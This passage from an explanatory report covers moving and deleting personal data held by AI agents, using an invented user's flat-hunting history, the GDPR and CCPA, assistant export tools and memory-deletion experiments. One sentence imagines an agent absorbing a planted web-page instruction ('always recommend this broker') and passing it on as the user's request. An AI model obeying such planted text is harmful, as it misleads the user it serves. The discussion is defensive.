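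Neither right may adversely affect the rights and freedoms of other people. Suppose Maya told the agent her sister's income because her sister had offered to guarantee the rent. The Working Party would have allowed the transfer but barred the new provider from using the sister's details for its own purposes, such as marketing. It also accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, but not that a business risk alone could justify a refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company relying on trade secrets must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests. That case was about explaining an automated credit assessment, and it doesn't bind English courts. Still, a provider would struggle to argue that "Maya prefers flats near her office" reveals how its system works.

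Two newer EU laws cover some agents, though neither applies in England. The Data Act gives people access to data from connected products, and it covers virtual assistants insofar as they interact with such products. A user could get the record of an agent turning the heating down, but not its conclusion that the household is short of money, because the Act excludes inferred data. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to offer continuous, real-time portability, which would let users keep an up-to-date copy of their data and leave at any time. It applies only to services the European Commission has designated. In March 2026 DTI reported that the Open Markets Institute and others were asking the Commission to designate virtual assistants and chatbots.

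### Whether inferred preferences should move too

One reason to make providers hand over their inferences in a portable form is that losing them is a large part of what makes leaving hard. Another is that Maya supplied the data behind them. Providers can reply that they paid for the system that drew the inferences, and that a rival would benefit from it without paying.

This reply isn't very strong, because handing over conclusions about one person doesn't hand over the system. But the case for transfer is also weaker than it looks. If Maya gets all 6,000 turns, a new agent can work out most of the same things again, and a newer model might do it better. She loses more when an inference came from behaviour that isn't in the transcript, such as closing a listing after two seconds. Even then, she can get the record of what she opened and closed under Article 20, because it is observed data.

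The bigger worry is mistakes, because the new agent might treat even the 80 or so poorly supported memories as settled facts. On balance, providers should hand over inferences on request, label them as inferences, and include each one's date and the message that prompted it. The user should be able to review them before the new agent acts on any.

### What the main assistants export and import

Most people will use whatever transfer tools their assistant offers. These can move transcripts, saved memories or a summary the old assistant writes for the purpose.

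ChatGPT's export contains conversations and other account data, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the export includes memories. According to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*, a user who switches accounts can upload the old conversations to a new chat, where ChatGPT can refer to them. They don't reappear as separate chats, and memories, custom instructions and settings don't transfer.

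Claude's export includes conversations, account data and voice recordings but not the original files a user uploaded. MemoryPlugin, a company that makes memory tools, says the export also contains a file of memories, which Anthropic's description doesn't mention. Either way, users can view their memories in the settings or ask Claude to write them out word for word.

Claude's feature for importing memories from another assistant is a prompt, as the programmer Simon Willison points out. The user copies it from Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, gives it to the old assistant and pastes the reply into Claude. Claude then picks out key information and stores it as separate memories. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, so it could leave out both Maya's health condition and her rent limit.

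Gemini accepts more. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced two imports for personal accounts in March, one for a summary and one for a full chat history. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* allows five ZIP files a day, each up to 5 GB, far more than Maya's text would fill. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including to train AI models. The help page still listed the UK as excluded in late April 2026, but by then Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* had promised both imports there within a couple of weeks. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still promoting the imports in November.

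Meta lets people export information from the Meta AI app and website, its Vibes app and its AI glasses. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta also imports chat files from other services.

| Assistant | What a user can take out | What it accepts from another assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Transcripts and other account data, plus a viewable memory summary that may omit details | An uploaded file, as reference within one chat |
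| Claude | Transcripts and account data without uploaded files, plus saved memories as text | A summary that the old assistant writes |
| Gemini | Chat activity, through the Google Takeout download service | A summary that the old assistant writes, and full transcripts |
| Meta AI | Account information as HTML or JSON files | Chat files |

Nothing in the table transfers an agent's permissions or scheduled tasks. That is safer than transferring them automatically, but it means people can transfer mostly chatbot records. DTI's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) explains why the rest is harder to transfer. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software around it that holds its tools, memory, working files and permissions. Personal data can be in any of these, and DTI finds it much less clear where that data is than where chat histories are.

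### Formats and transfer tools

DTI has concentrated on the easier part, a common format for conversations. According to DTI's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024), it began this work with the AI company Inflection. It now has a specification covering messages, context and metadata such as dates. According to DTI's *AI & Data Portability*, users should also be able to move personal data that customises an AI service, but not model weights or general training data. The conversation format alone doesn't make that possible. It would carry Maya's remark about £1,650 with its date, but it isn't designed to carry the agent's working files or its standing order to contact landlords.

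A common format is useful even if AI services can read almost anything, because it can reliably record who wrote a sentence and when. A new agent that has to guess may mistake the old agent's suggestion for Maya's decision. *Portable Memory* proposes storing memories in plain files that the user holds. The receiving system makes no changes to any fields it doesn't recognise, so a label such as "inferred, never confirmed" could survive a move through a service that doesn't use it.

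The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, has built Selective Memory, a tool for people who want to move only part of their history. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, the tool reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file and uses keywords and patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive. The user decides which to keep and what to black out, and the tool produces a clean file for the new service. The whole process runs on the user's own device.

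The tool is more a demonstration than a finished product. Users have to install the programming language Python and review conversations individually. If Maya's 6,000 turns fell into 600 conversations and she spent half a minute on each, the review would take five hours. Keywords may catch the name of an illness but miss the code name of a product her employer hasn't launched. The tool cleans only the copy she takes with her, so whatever she leaves out stays with the old provider until the provider deletes it.

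The Human Context Protocol would let a user change agents without moving most of their information. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab report, describes a store of personal context that the user controls and shares in parts, by role, consent and purpose. The lab's *Portable memory* presents the protocol as the layer through which AI systems would exchange what the user has authorised. Maya could share her rent limit for flat-hunting and her health condition only for medical appointments. To leave an agent, she would withdraw its permission and give the next one access to the same store. Anything the old agent had already copied or worked out would stay with that agent.

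Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, propose something similar, a memory "hub" that the user chooses and that apps read and update. They rightly consider incentives the main challenge, because a provider that benefits from knowing Maya better than its rivals do has little reason to write its best guesses about her into a store those rivals can read.

### One agent briefing another

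Until such a store exists, the closest thing to a handover between agents is a summary that the old agent writes. In its prompt for this summary, Anthropic asks the old assistant to list every memory with its date, in the user's own words where possible, without grouping or omitting anything, and then to say whether the list is complete.

The old assistant's confirmation that it has listed every memory is weak evidence, because the application may have loaded only part of what the provider holds. The assistant could list 300 of Maya's 900 memories and confirm in good faith that there are no more. It is better to compare the number of entries listed with the number the provider holds.

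Errors can also build up, because one model writes the list and another decides what to store. Neither Anthropic nor Google gives an error rate in its instructions. As a hypothetical example, if each step handled 95% of entries correctly, roughly 90 of Maya's 900 memories would be missing or wrong. Some errors would matter, such as a rent limit without its date. If the old agent had picked up a planted instruction from a web page, such as "always recommend this broker", the list might present it as Maya's own request.

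The summary can leak an employer's secrets too, since the prompt asks about jobs and projects. Suppose Maya had used her agent to draft a memo about shops her employer planned to close. A line about the closures could end up with a company that has no agreement with the employer and may train its models on imported text. OpenAI doesn't offer self-service exports from business workspaces, but an employee can still paste the prompt into the work agent and copy the reply into a personal account.

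Anthropic suggests editing the prompt to exclude sensitive information, but this relies on the old agent recognising what is secret, and it may not have been told that the closures were. Maya should instead read the summary before pasting it anywhere. For a work agent, the employer should check the export, because it knows which projects are confidential. DTI's registry for vetting companies that receive personal data addresses a different risk, since even a trustworthy recipient shouldn't get the memo.

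### Maya's export, item by item

Maya's old provider is as invented as she is, so assume that it sends her everything she is entitled to.

Most of the file is the 6,000 conversation turns. She passes on the flat-hunting and everyday planning and leaves out the conversations about her test results. The memory that combines her health condition with her rent limit needs to be split. Her new agent needs to know that she wants a short commute, but not why. She passes on the £1,650 rent limit with its date and a note that it applied to one search, so that the new agent asks before using it again.

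She should read the other memories before importing them. At eight seconds each, reading all 900 would take two hours. Most of the 126 or so reasonable inferences will probably be worth keeping. She might well leave out the guess that she would pay more to live next to her office, even if it is true, because an agent with that memory may bargain less hard. She can also leave out the 80 or so inferences with little support, unless she recognises them as correct. Her sister's income isn't needed either, since a new agent only needs "has a guarantor" at first.

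Embeddings aren't worth transferring, because a different model can't use these lists of numbers and the new provider can make its own from the text. An adapter, if the provider trained one, isn't worth transferring either, because it works only with the model it was made for. The payslips and references she uploaded may be missing from the export, so she should check that she still has the originals.

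The file shouldn't contain login tokens. If it does, anyone who opens it might be able to read her email, and she should cancel the tokens at once. She connects the new agent to her accounts, then checks that the old standing instruction about flats is gone before writing a new one. Otherwise two agents will contact landlords on her behalf.

Maya keeps the activity log and uses it to write to the landlords. The full export on her laptop is also a readable record of 18 months of her life. Tech and Social Cohesion raises this danger for people in conflict zones, whose phones may be searched at checkpoints, but a stolen laptop would expose Maya too. She should encrypt the file and keep it safe, because she may have the only complete copy once the old provider has deleted its records.

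## What the law requires to be erased and what may be kept

Maya, the invented user, has checked her export and now asks her old provider to delete everything it holds about her. Her legal right to deletion covers a record only if one of six grounds applies and no exception does, so the provider may have to delete some records but not others.

### Finding a ground for deletion

Article 17 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) lists the grounds for erasure. The UK version, which protects Maya, has the same ones. The most useful ground for her is that the provider no longer needs the data for its original purpose. Her provider collected her messages to run an agent for her, and it no longer runs one, so this ground should cover most of her 6,000 turns and 900 memories.

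Maya's health condition gives her two more grounds for deletion. A company normally needs a person's explicit consent to use health data, and if Maya withdraws hers, the provider has to delete the data unless it has another legal basis. She may also never have consented. Telling an agent that her condition makes the commute hard isn't obviously agreeing to a lasting note that she is ill. If she didn't agree, the provider was probably using the note unlawfully, which is also a ground for deletion. Many people could make this argument, since Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT often saved sensitive memories without a detectable request.

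Companies can also use data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's interests. A provider might rely on this to improve its service with old chats. Maya can object, and the provider has to stop and delete the data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. If it uses the data for direct marketing, it has to stop regardless of its reasons. The two remaining grounds cover data that another law requires the company to delete, and data that an online service collected from a child on the basis of consent.

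### The deadline and the other companies involved

As with a portability request, the provider has a month to respond. It can extend this to as long as three months, but it has to explain the extension to Maya within the first month. If it refuses, it has to give its reasons and tell her that she can complain to the regulator or go to court. It can ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts, so she should write before she loses access to the email address on the account.

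The GDPR doesn't require an erasure request to use particular wording, so typing "Delete everything you know about me" to the agent may well count as one. But the agent might clear its saved memories without alerting anyone who could search the rest of the provider's systems, so Maya should also email the provider's privacy team.

Under Article 19, the provider must also notify everyone it gave the data to that the data has been deleted, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must tell Maya who they are if she asks. Suppose the provider gave her £1,650 limit to a property-search app. The app's operator may be a controller with its own reasons for keeping the figure, so she should get the list and write to the operator herself.

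Deleted data can return when companies share it. In *Proximus* (2022), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, a man asked the Belgian phone company Proximus to remove his details from its directories, and it did. His own phone company then sent Proximus a routine update that didn't mark his details as confidential, and Proximus's system automatically published them again. The Court held that Proximus had to notify both the company that had supplied his details and the companies it had sent them to that he had withdrawn his consent. An agent's provider could make the same mistake by deleting Maya's rent limit and then importing it again from a connected app.

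If an employer controls the data, the provider is a processor and doesn't decide whether to delete it. Maya has to send her request to the employer, and the provider has to help the employer carry it out. When the service ends, the employer chooses under Article 28(3)(g) whether the provider deletes or returns the data, and that choice covers all its staff at once. If the employer chooses return, the provider must still delete its own copies unless the law requires it to keep them.

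### Deletion that nobody asks for

Even if Maya never sends a request, the provider can't keep her profile forever, because Article 5 of the GDPR forbids companies to keep data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. Lawyers call this storage limitation. The law doesn't set a number of years, so the company has to work out a period for each purpose and tell its users how long that period is, or at least how it will decide.

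In 2022 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined the chat service Discord €800,000 for several breaches, including failing to set and respect a data retention period. Discord's database held about 2.5 million accounts of French users who hadn't used them for more than three years. Discord then adopted a rule of deleting accounts after two years of inactivity. If Maya's provider did the same, it would have to delete her profile two years after she stopped using the agent, even if she had forgotten the account existed.

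A company can also keep data for too long even if the data is still useful. Germany's public insolvency register removes the record of a person's discharge from debt after six months, but the credit agency SCHUFA kept its own copy for three years. Although lenders would still have wanted to see it, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that SCHUFA could not lawfully keep the copy longer than the public register did and had to delete it.

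Storage limitation is harder to apply to an agent while the user is still a customer. Maya's rent limit applied to one search, so the provider arguably should have deleted it once she found a flat. But the provider can answer that people pay for a personal agent because it remembers things that might be useful later. This is a reasonable answer only until the customer leaves, because the provider then has nobody to remember things for.

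Closing an account is different from requesting erasure. If Maya only closes her account, the provider has to delete whatever it no longer needs, but on its own timetable. Requesting erasure starts the one-month deadline and lets her demand reasons for anything the provider keeps, so she should request it separately if she also wants her data erased. She could also request erasure without closing the account, for example to remove the record of her health condition but keep using the agent.

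### Whether the agent's guesses about her are personal data

Maya's right covers only her personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. What she typed clearly qualifies. The provider might argue that it owns its guesses about her, such as "Maya would pay more for a flat next to her office", because they are its own analysis.

An older judgment, *YS and Others* (2014), gives this argument some support. Applicants for Dutch residence permits had asked to see the internal legal analysis of their cases. The Court of Justice held that the facts about them in the documents were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. The Court took a broader view three years later in *Nowak*, the case about an examiner's comments on a candidate's script. It held that personal data includes opinions and assessments if they relate to the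 person because of their content, purpose or effect. The guess about Maya passes all three tests, because it describes her, the agent uses it to choose flats for her, and it affects which ones she sees. It is much more like the examiner's comments than an official's view of immigration law.

In *Nowak*, the Court also said that a candidate may be entitled to have the answers and the examiner's comments erased, meaning destroyed, after a time. The judgment predates Brexit, so it is still part of the law that English courts apply, though higher courts can depart from it. Under *Nowak*, the roughly 210 memories that go beyond what Maya told the agent are her personal data, just like the other 690.

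An inference can also be sensitive even when the facts behind it are not. Lithuania published declarations of interests that named some officials' spouses or partners, and a reader could often work out an official's sexual orientation from the name. In *OT* (2022), the Court held that publishing such details counts as processing special category data. By the same reasoning, a set of memories about Maya's clinic visits and need for a lift could be health data even if none of them names her condition. English courts don't have to follow *OT*, but they can take it into account.

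A wrong guess about a person is still personal data. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery recommendation for a friend, leading the system to conclude that the user is no longer allergic. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have it corrected. Maya could use that right while she is still a customer, but once she has left, it is simpler to have the entry deleted.

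A provider can keep general findings that no longer relate to anyone in particular. If it worked out from thousands of searches that people will pay 8% more to live near work, it can keep that figure after deleting Maya's profile. Whether a trained model contains personal data is a harder question, discussed with the methods for removing data from models.

A provider can't get the same result by replacing Maya's name with a code and keeping the key. The data is still personal for the provider, which can use the key to identify her. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), however, the Court accepted that coded data may not be personal for a recipient that has no realistic way of identifying anyone. An outside firm that held a coded copy of Maya's profile might owe her nothing under the GDPR, although 900 detailed memories would probably identify her without a name.

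### Agents that people run at home

The GDPR doesn't apply when an individual handles data for purely personal or household purposes. If Maya ran an agent entirely on her own computer, she would have no company to ask for erasure and would have to delete the files herself. She could also keep a record of her sister's income in them without becoming a controller.

The exemption disadvantages people whose data is on someone else's machine. Suppose Maya had shared an agent that her flatmate ran at home, and Maya then moved out. If the flatmate used it only for household matters, Maya would have no right under the GDPR to make the flatmate delete what the agent had learned about her. She might have a claim for breach of confidence if the flatmate passed on her secrets, but getting the data deleted that way would cost much more than a GDPR erasure request.

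The Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the exemption didn't cover a woman who had published details about fellow church volunteers on a public website. In *Ryneš* (2014), it didn't cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. So the flatmate would lose the exemption by having the agent post publicly about Maya, and probably also by using the agent to run a business.

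Companies that supply the tools for household use don't get the exemption either. Many agents that people run at home send each request to a model on a company's servers. Maya could wipe her laptop and still have to ask that company to delete what it received.

### What a provider may keep

Even when Maya has a ground for deletion, the provider can refuse if an exception applies. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide, *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists five exceptions. A company may keep data it needs for freedom of expression, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics, or for legal claims.

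The exceptions for freedom of expression and public health will rarely help the provider of a flat-hunting agent. Under UK law, commercial research can now count as scientific, but the research exception applies only if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. A provider with millions of users would struggle to show that losing one user's data would have that effect.

The answer is clearer when the law requires a company to keep records. A UK company generally has to keep its accounting records for six years, so the provider can keep Maya's invoices. But it doesn't need her conversations to prove that she paid £20 a month.

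The exception for legal claims is more open to abuse. Maya has six years to sue for breach of contract in England, and a cautious lawyer for the provider might want to keep her entire profile until then in case she does. That reasoning would defeat the right to erasure for almost every customer. The exception covers only data necessary for a claim, so the provider ought to identify a particular dispute, or at least a realistic one, and keep only the records relevant to it.

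Security and fraud are not on the list, but a provider can still keep some records for these purposes. A recent login record may still be necessary for detecting intruders after its owner has left, and in that case the main ground for deletion doesn't apply yet. If Maya objects, the provider has to show that its reasons outweigh hers. It could probably do that for three months of login records, but not for her rent limit, which doesn't help detect intruders.

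American law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material and to preserve what they report for a year. The GDPR's exception to erasure for legal obligations doesn't cover obligations under American law, but the UK separately lets companies refuse erasure where it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. Either rule would justify keeping the reported material and the details of the account it came from, but not keeping every user's chats in case some turned out to be criminal.

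### The order to preserve deleted ChatGPT chats

The best-known case of a company having to keep data its users had deleted comes from the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other news publishers brought against OpenAI. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the court wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of evidence that users had infringed copyright with ChatGPT. Someone who used it to get around a newspaper's paywall might have had a reason to delete the chat.

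On 13 May 2025, New York magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. The court refused to reconsider or narrow the order a few days later, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI formally objected on 3 June in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025). It called the order unprecedented and argued that it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people.

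The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and to most developers who used OpenAI's models in their own products. It didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or to developers whose contracts said that OpenAI would store nothing. The order therefore prevented people with personal accounts from permanently deleting their chats, which employees of companies with ChatGPT Enterprise could still do.

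In August the judge approved a plan to examine a sample of the deleted chats (MLex, *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge*, 2025). On 9 October the court approved an agreement between the two sides. Under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), the general duty to preserve new data ended as of 26 September, about four and a half months after it began.

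MLex reported that under the agreement OpenAI would keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and would keep preserving new outputs from certain accounts the parties had agreed on. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) added on 22 October that the newspaper was still demanding a set of user data from April to September.

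It is doubtful whether the GDPR allowed OpenAI to keep European users' chats in the meantime. The exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, or domestic law in the UK version, so an American court order doesn't qualify. The exception for legal claims has no such limit, but it applies only when keeping the data is necessary for the claim. Keeping everyone's deleted chats looks excessive, since the parties later agreed to examine a sample. The publishers could fairly reply that the chats had to be kept until a sample could be taken. That may justify a short pause in deletion, but four months is rather long to agree on a sample.

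If Maya had deleted her chats in July 2025 and her provider had been under the same order, the provider would have kept her rent limit until at least the autumn. But it would have had to store it separately and keep it only for the lawsuit. A legal hold does not allow a company to put old chats back into its product, let alone use them for a letting agency.

### Keeping data without using it

Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person can sometimes require a company to store their data but do almost nothing else with it, which the law calls restriction. They can request this while the company checks a claim that the data is inaccurate or considers an objection to its use. They can also choose restriction instead of deletion when the company has used the data unlawfully, or when the company no longer needs the data but the person needs it for a legal claim.

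Maya might have such a claim. If she has to pay the holding deposit that her old agent promised a landlord after she left, her best evidence against the provider will be its log of what the agent did. The provider would benefit from deleting that log. She should ask for its restriction in the same message that asks for the rest to be deleted.

The provider could then use the log only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for important reasons of public interest. It would also have to warn her before lifting the restriction.

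### How organisations handle requests in practice

In 2025, thirty-two data protection authorities in the EEA investigated how organisations handle erasure. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance average, and a few rated it high.

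That may be too generous. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and got 764 answers, and organisations that ignore a regulator's questionnaire probably don't take more care over requests from the public. More than half of the answers came from public bodies, few of which run anything like a personal agent. Most of the organisations hadn't received a single erasure request in the previous two years, so the survey often measured how ready they were rather than what they had done.

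The most common failing, found by seventeen authorities, was that organisations had no procedure for handling requests, or had one that was incomplete or out of date. Some organisations had trouble finding all the data they held about a person, and one believed that emails didn't count. Providers of agents will probably have the same trouble, because agents spread one remark across several kinds of record. A provider that searches only its transcripts will sincerely but mistakenly tell a former user that it has deleted everything.

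Some organisations thought that letting people delete an account or an app was enough, even though they kept the data in their internal systems. Others applied the exceptions automatically, without looking at the particular request. However, the authorities that ran enforcement investigations found that most refusals were justified.

Half of the authorities were worried about backups, which many organisations left out of the erasure process without giving a reason. A backup is a copy that lets a company recover from an accident or attack, and altering it can make it useless for recovery. The EDPB accepts that deleting individual records from backups isn't always advisable, but an organisation that leaves them there has to keep track of erasure requests and carry them out again on any system it restores. If Maya's provider deletes her profile in March and restores a February backup in April,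 it has to delete her profile again.

Many organisations anonymised data instead of deleting it, and some did this badly, masking only part of a record or replacing a name with a code. An agent's memories would be especially hard to anonymise well. A note that mentions Maya's condition, job and street could still identify her after her name is removed.

The review also found better practices. One organisation uses a tool that removes a person's data from all its systems when the retention period ends, holds it for a month in a separate system that staff can't open, and then permanently erases it. Others use software that automatically produces a record proving the deletion. An agent's provider could do both if it knew where all the copies were.

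### California

If Maya lived in Los Angeles, she would rely on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which covers businesses above a certain size. She could request deletion without giving a reason. The business would have 45 days to respond and could take another 45 if it told her in time. It would also have to pass the request on to its contractors and to companies that had bought the data.

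As Loomba and Leong explain, California's CCPA explicitly treats an inference as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of a consumer. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people can generally demand to see the inferences a business has drawn about them, even those drawn from public information.

But the right to delete is narrower than the right to see. It covers only personal information that the business collected from the consumer. Watching what Maya clicks on counts as collecting, but drawing conclusions about her probably doesn't. If Maya lived in California, she could read all 900 memories but require the business to delete only about 690, and it could keep the other 210. Oddly, the business could have to delete the £1,650 figure but be allowed to keep a note that she can afford more than she admits.

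The CCPA also bars a business from keeping personal information for longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose it has disclosed, so the business should eventually have to delete the inferences too. But it can refuse to delete information it needs for internal uses that fit the consumer's reasonable expectations. A former user probably wouldn't expect any internal use of her rent limit, but the wording gives a business more room to argue for keeping it than Article 17 does.

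### Whether the EU has changed the rules

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes hadn't become law by early December 2026. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but final talks can't start until the European Parliament has a position too. Parliament has paused its negotiations because of a split within its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business organisation.

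One proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that data wouldn't necessarily count as personal for a company just because someone else could identify the person. Firms holding coded copies of an agent's memories could then have escaped erasure requests more easily. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected the change after European data protection authorities objected.

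A proposal about AI survived. The Austrian campaign group noyb objects in its *AI* that companies would automatically have a legitimate interest in using almost any personal data in connection with AI, including chats from many years ago. White describes the proposal more mildly, as clarifying the legal basis for using data in AI training while keeping safeguards. If noyb is right, former users in the EU would find it harder to argue that a provider was using their old chats unlawfully. They would have to object to the use instead, and most wouldn't do so if they hadn't heard about it. The UK wouldn't have to adopt any of this, so Maya's rights would stay the same.

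### Sorting Maya's records

The table applies if Maya lives in England, signed up for the agent herself and asks for restriction of the log she needs. All article numbers refer to the UK GDPR.

| Record | Result | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 conversation turns and uploaded documents | Delete, apart from any messages about the disputed deposit | The provider no longer needs them, Article 17(1)(a) |
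| 900 memories, including guesses | Delete | The same ground, since inferences are personal data too |
| Anything about her health condition | Delete | She withdraws her consent, or never gave it, Article 17(1)(b) or (d) |
| Embeddings and any adapter trained on her alone | Delete | Article 17(1)(a), as long as they still relate to her |
| Login tokens and standing orders | Cancel, then delete | Article 17(1)(a) |
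| The rent limit sent to a property-search app | Tell the app about the deletion | Article 19 |
| The log and messages about the disputed deposit | Restrict | She needs them for a legal claim, Article 18(1)(c) |
| Invoices | Keep for six years | Legal obligation, Article 17(3)(b) |
| Recent login records | Keep for a short, fixed period | Still necessary for security, Articles 5(1)(e) and 6(1)(f) |
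| Backup copies | Keep out of use until the provider overwrites them | No clear exception, but regulators accept some delay |
| Her erasure request and the provider's reply | Keep, with as little detail as possible | The provider has to be able to show that it complied, Article 5(2) |

The provider should describe what it deleted in general terms, such as "900 memories", because a list that quoted the memories would recreate the profile. The £1,650 limit therefore shouldn't appear in anything the provider keeps, except perhaps the restricted log. The log may well contain the figure because the agent had a standing instruction to enquire about flats under that price. If the deposit claim doesn't depend on the figure, the provider should redact it.

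## Deleting a user from the agent's memory and testing the result

Maya, the invented user, has asked her old provider to delete her 6,000 conversation turns and 900 memories. Even if the provider tries in good faith, its records could still contain her health condition or her £1,650 rent limit, because its delete function may miss copies and other records may reveal the same facts.

### What the delete controls reach

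ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all hide a deleted chat from the user straight away and remove it from storage later. The table draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Google's general deletion policy.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a deleted chat leaves storage | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | After about two months, or up to six months for backups |
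| What happens to memories made from it | They may remain | They remain | Gemini stops using the chat to personalise answers |
| What the company may keep for longer | Chats it has separated from the account or needs for legal or security reasons | Chats flagged for breaking its rules (up to two years), feedback (five years) and de-identified training data (up to five years) | Chats that human reviewers have read (up to three years) |

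A ChatGPT user who wants to remove one detail has to delete the memory, the chat, and any copies in files or connected apps. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. The option "Delete and turn off memory" clears what the summary shows but leaves the old chats in place. If the user later turns memory on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from those chats.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the older version of Claude's memory kept one summary of a user's chats and updated it within 24 hours of a deletion. The current version writes separate memories during the conversation, and these remain after the user deletes the chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that they are short files users can read, edit or delete. It is now easier to see what Claude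 has stored, but users have to delete the chat and the memories separately. "Reset memory" deletes all the memories at once, whereas "Pause memory" keeps them. Claude doesn't save health topics to memory by default, so Maya's condition might have stayed only in the chat.

Gemini deletes activity after 18 months unless the user changes the setting, so Maya's first chats would have begun to disappear just as she left. Before Google sends a chat to outside human reviewers, it disconnects the chat from the user's account, so deleting the account's activity no longer removes it. Disconnecting Maya's chats wouldn't remove what she typed about her health. A public link to a shared chat also remains after the user deletes the chat, according to Google's instructions for deleting Gemini activity.

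### Deleting a fact and deleting a person

To delete a user, a company needs to find all of that user's data but doesn't need to understand it. When someone closes a Google account, Google may wait up to 30 days in case they change their mind. It then sends the deleted user's ID to its products, which mark for deletion any cloud resources tied solely to that ID. This method works less well for records that lack the ID or belong to more than one person, such as a flat-hunting plan Maya shared with her sister.

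Deleting one fact and keeping the rest is much harder than deleting a whole user, because the company has to know which records reveal the fact. The main experiments test the deletion of single secrets or messages from a memory that otherwise stays in use, so they don't measure how well any provider deletes a whole user.

Deletion is rarely complete, and the records that remain can still matter to a former user. Maya's provider may keep her invoices, some login records and the log it needs for the dispute about the holding deposit. Suppose that log covers forty enquiries to landlords, and the most expensive flat cost £1,645 a month. Even if the provider redacted every mention of her £1,650 limit, a letting agency that saw the log could guess it to within a few pounds. The provider should therefore keep only the log entries about the disputed flat.

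### Copies in the agent's own summaries

Deleting a message can fail to remove its contents because the system may already have copied them into a summary. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with planted secrets. The researchers took 500 cases from LongMemEval, a set of long chat histories with questions about the user, and inserted three sentences of the form "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829" into each. There are more than five billion possible tokens, so a model that repeats one must have got it from the agent's memory.

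They first compared ways of storing the chats. When the system kept every message word for word, Google's Gemma 3 12B revealed 73% of the secrets under questioning. When the system stored only key facts about the user, the figure fell to 29%, because most of the summaries left the token out. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%. The pattern was almost the same with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

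Chen and colleagues then tested deletion, though on only 50 of the cases. They compared five procedures:

1. Do nothing, as a control.
2. Remove the secret from the original messages only.
3. Remove it from the messages and write new summaries of the affected sessions.
4. Remove it from messages and summaries alike, and drop anything left empty.
5. Replace it everywhere with a marker that reads "[REDACTED]".

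Deleting only the original messages left copies in the key-fact summaries, and Gemma still revealed 21% of the secrets, the same share as with no deletion. GPT-4o-mini revealed 22% after the same partial deletion. The three procedures that also dealt with the summaries reduced the figure to zero on both models.

Storing summaries instead of full chats therefore made secrets less likely to leak but harder to delete. The zeros are encouraging, but they come from a small test that counted only exact repetitions of the token. If a summary had turned "I have epilepsy" into "manages a neurological condition", a search for the original words would have missed it. The test also didn't check whether anyone could recover the secret from leftover embeddings.

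### Other records that give the secret away

A provider could find every copy of Maya's remark and still hold other records that reveal her condition. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around this problem. The "disclosure" is the message that states the secret, and the "evidence" is the records that help someone work it out. A "sufficient set" is a group of evidence records that together imply the secret, but no longer do if any one of them is removed.

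Let D be the disclosure and X the records that the provider deletes. The deletion is good enough when

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set S.

In plain words, the provider has to delete the disclosure and at least one record from every sufficient set.

Suppose that Maya's condition is epilepsy, and that the agent's memory holds these records:

- D: her message that epilepsy makes the commute hard
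- E1: a calendar entry in March for an appointment with Dr Shah
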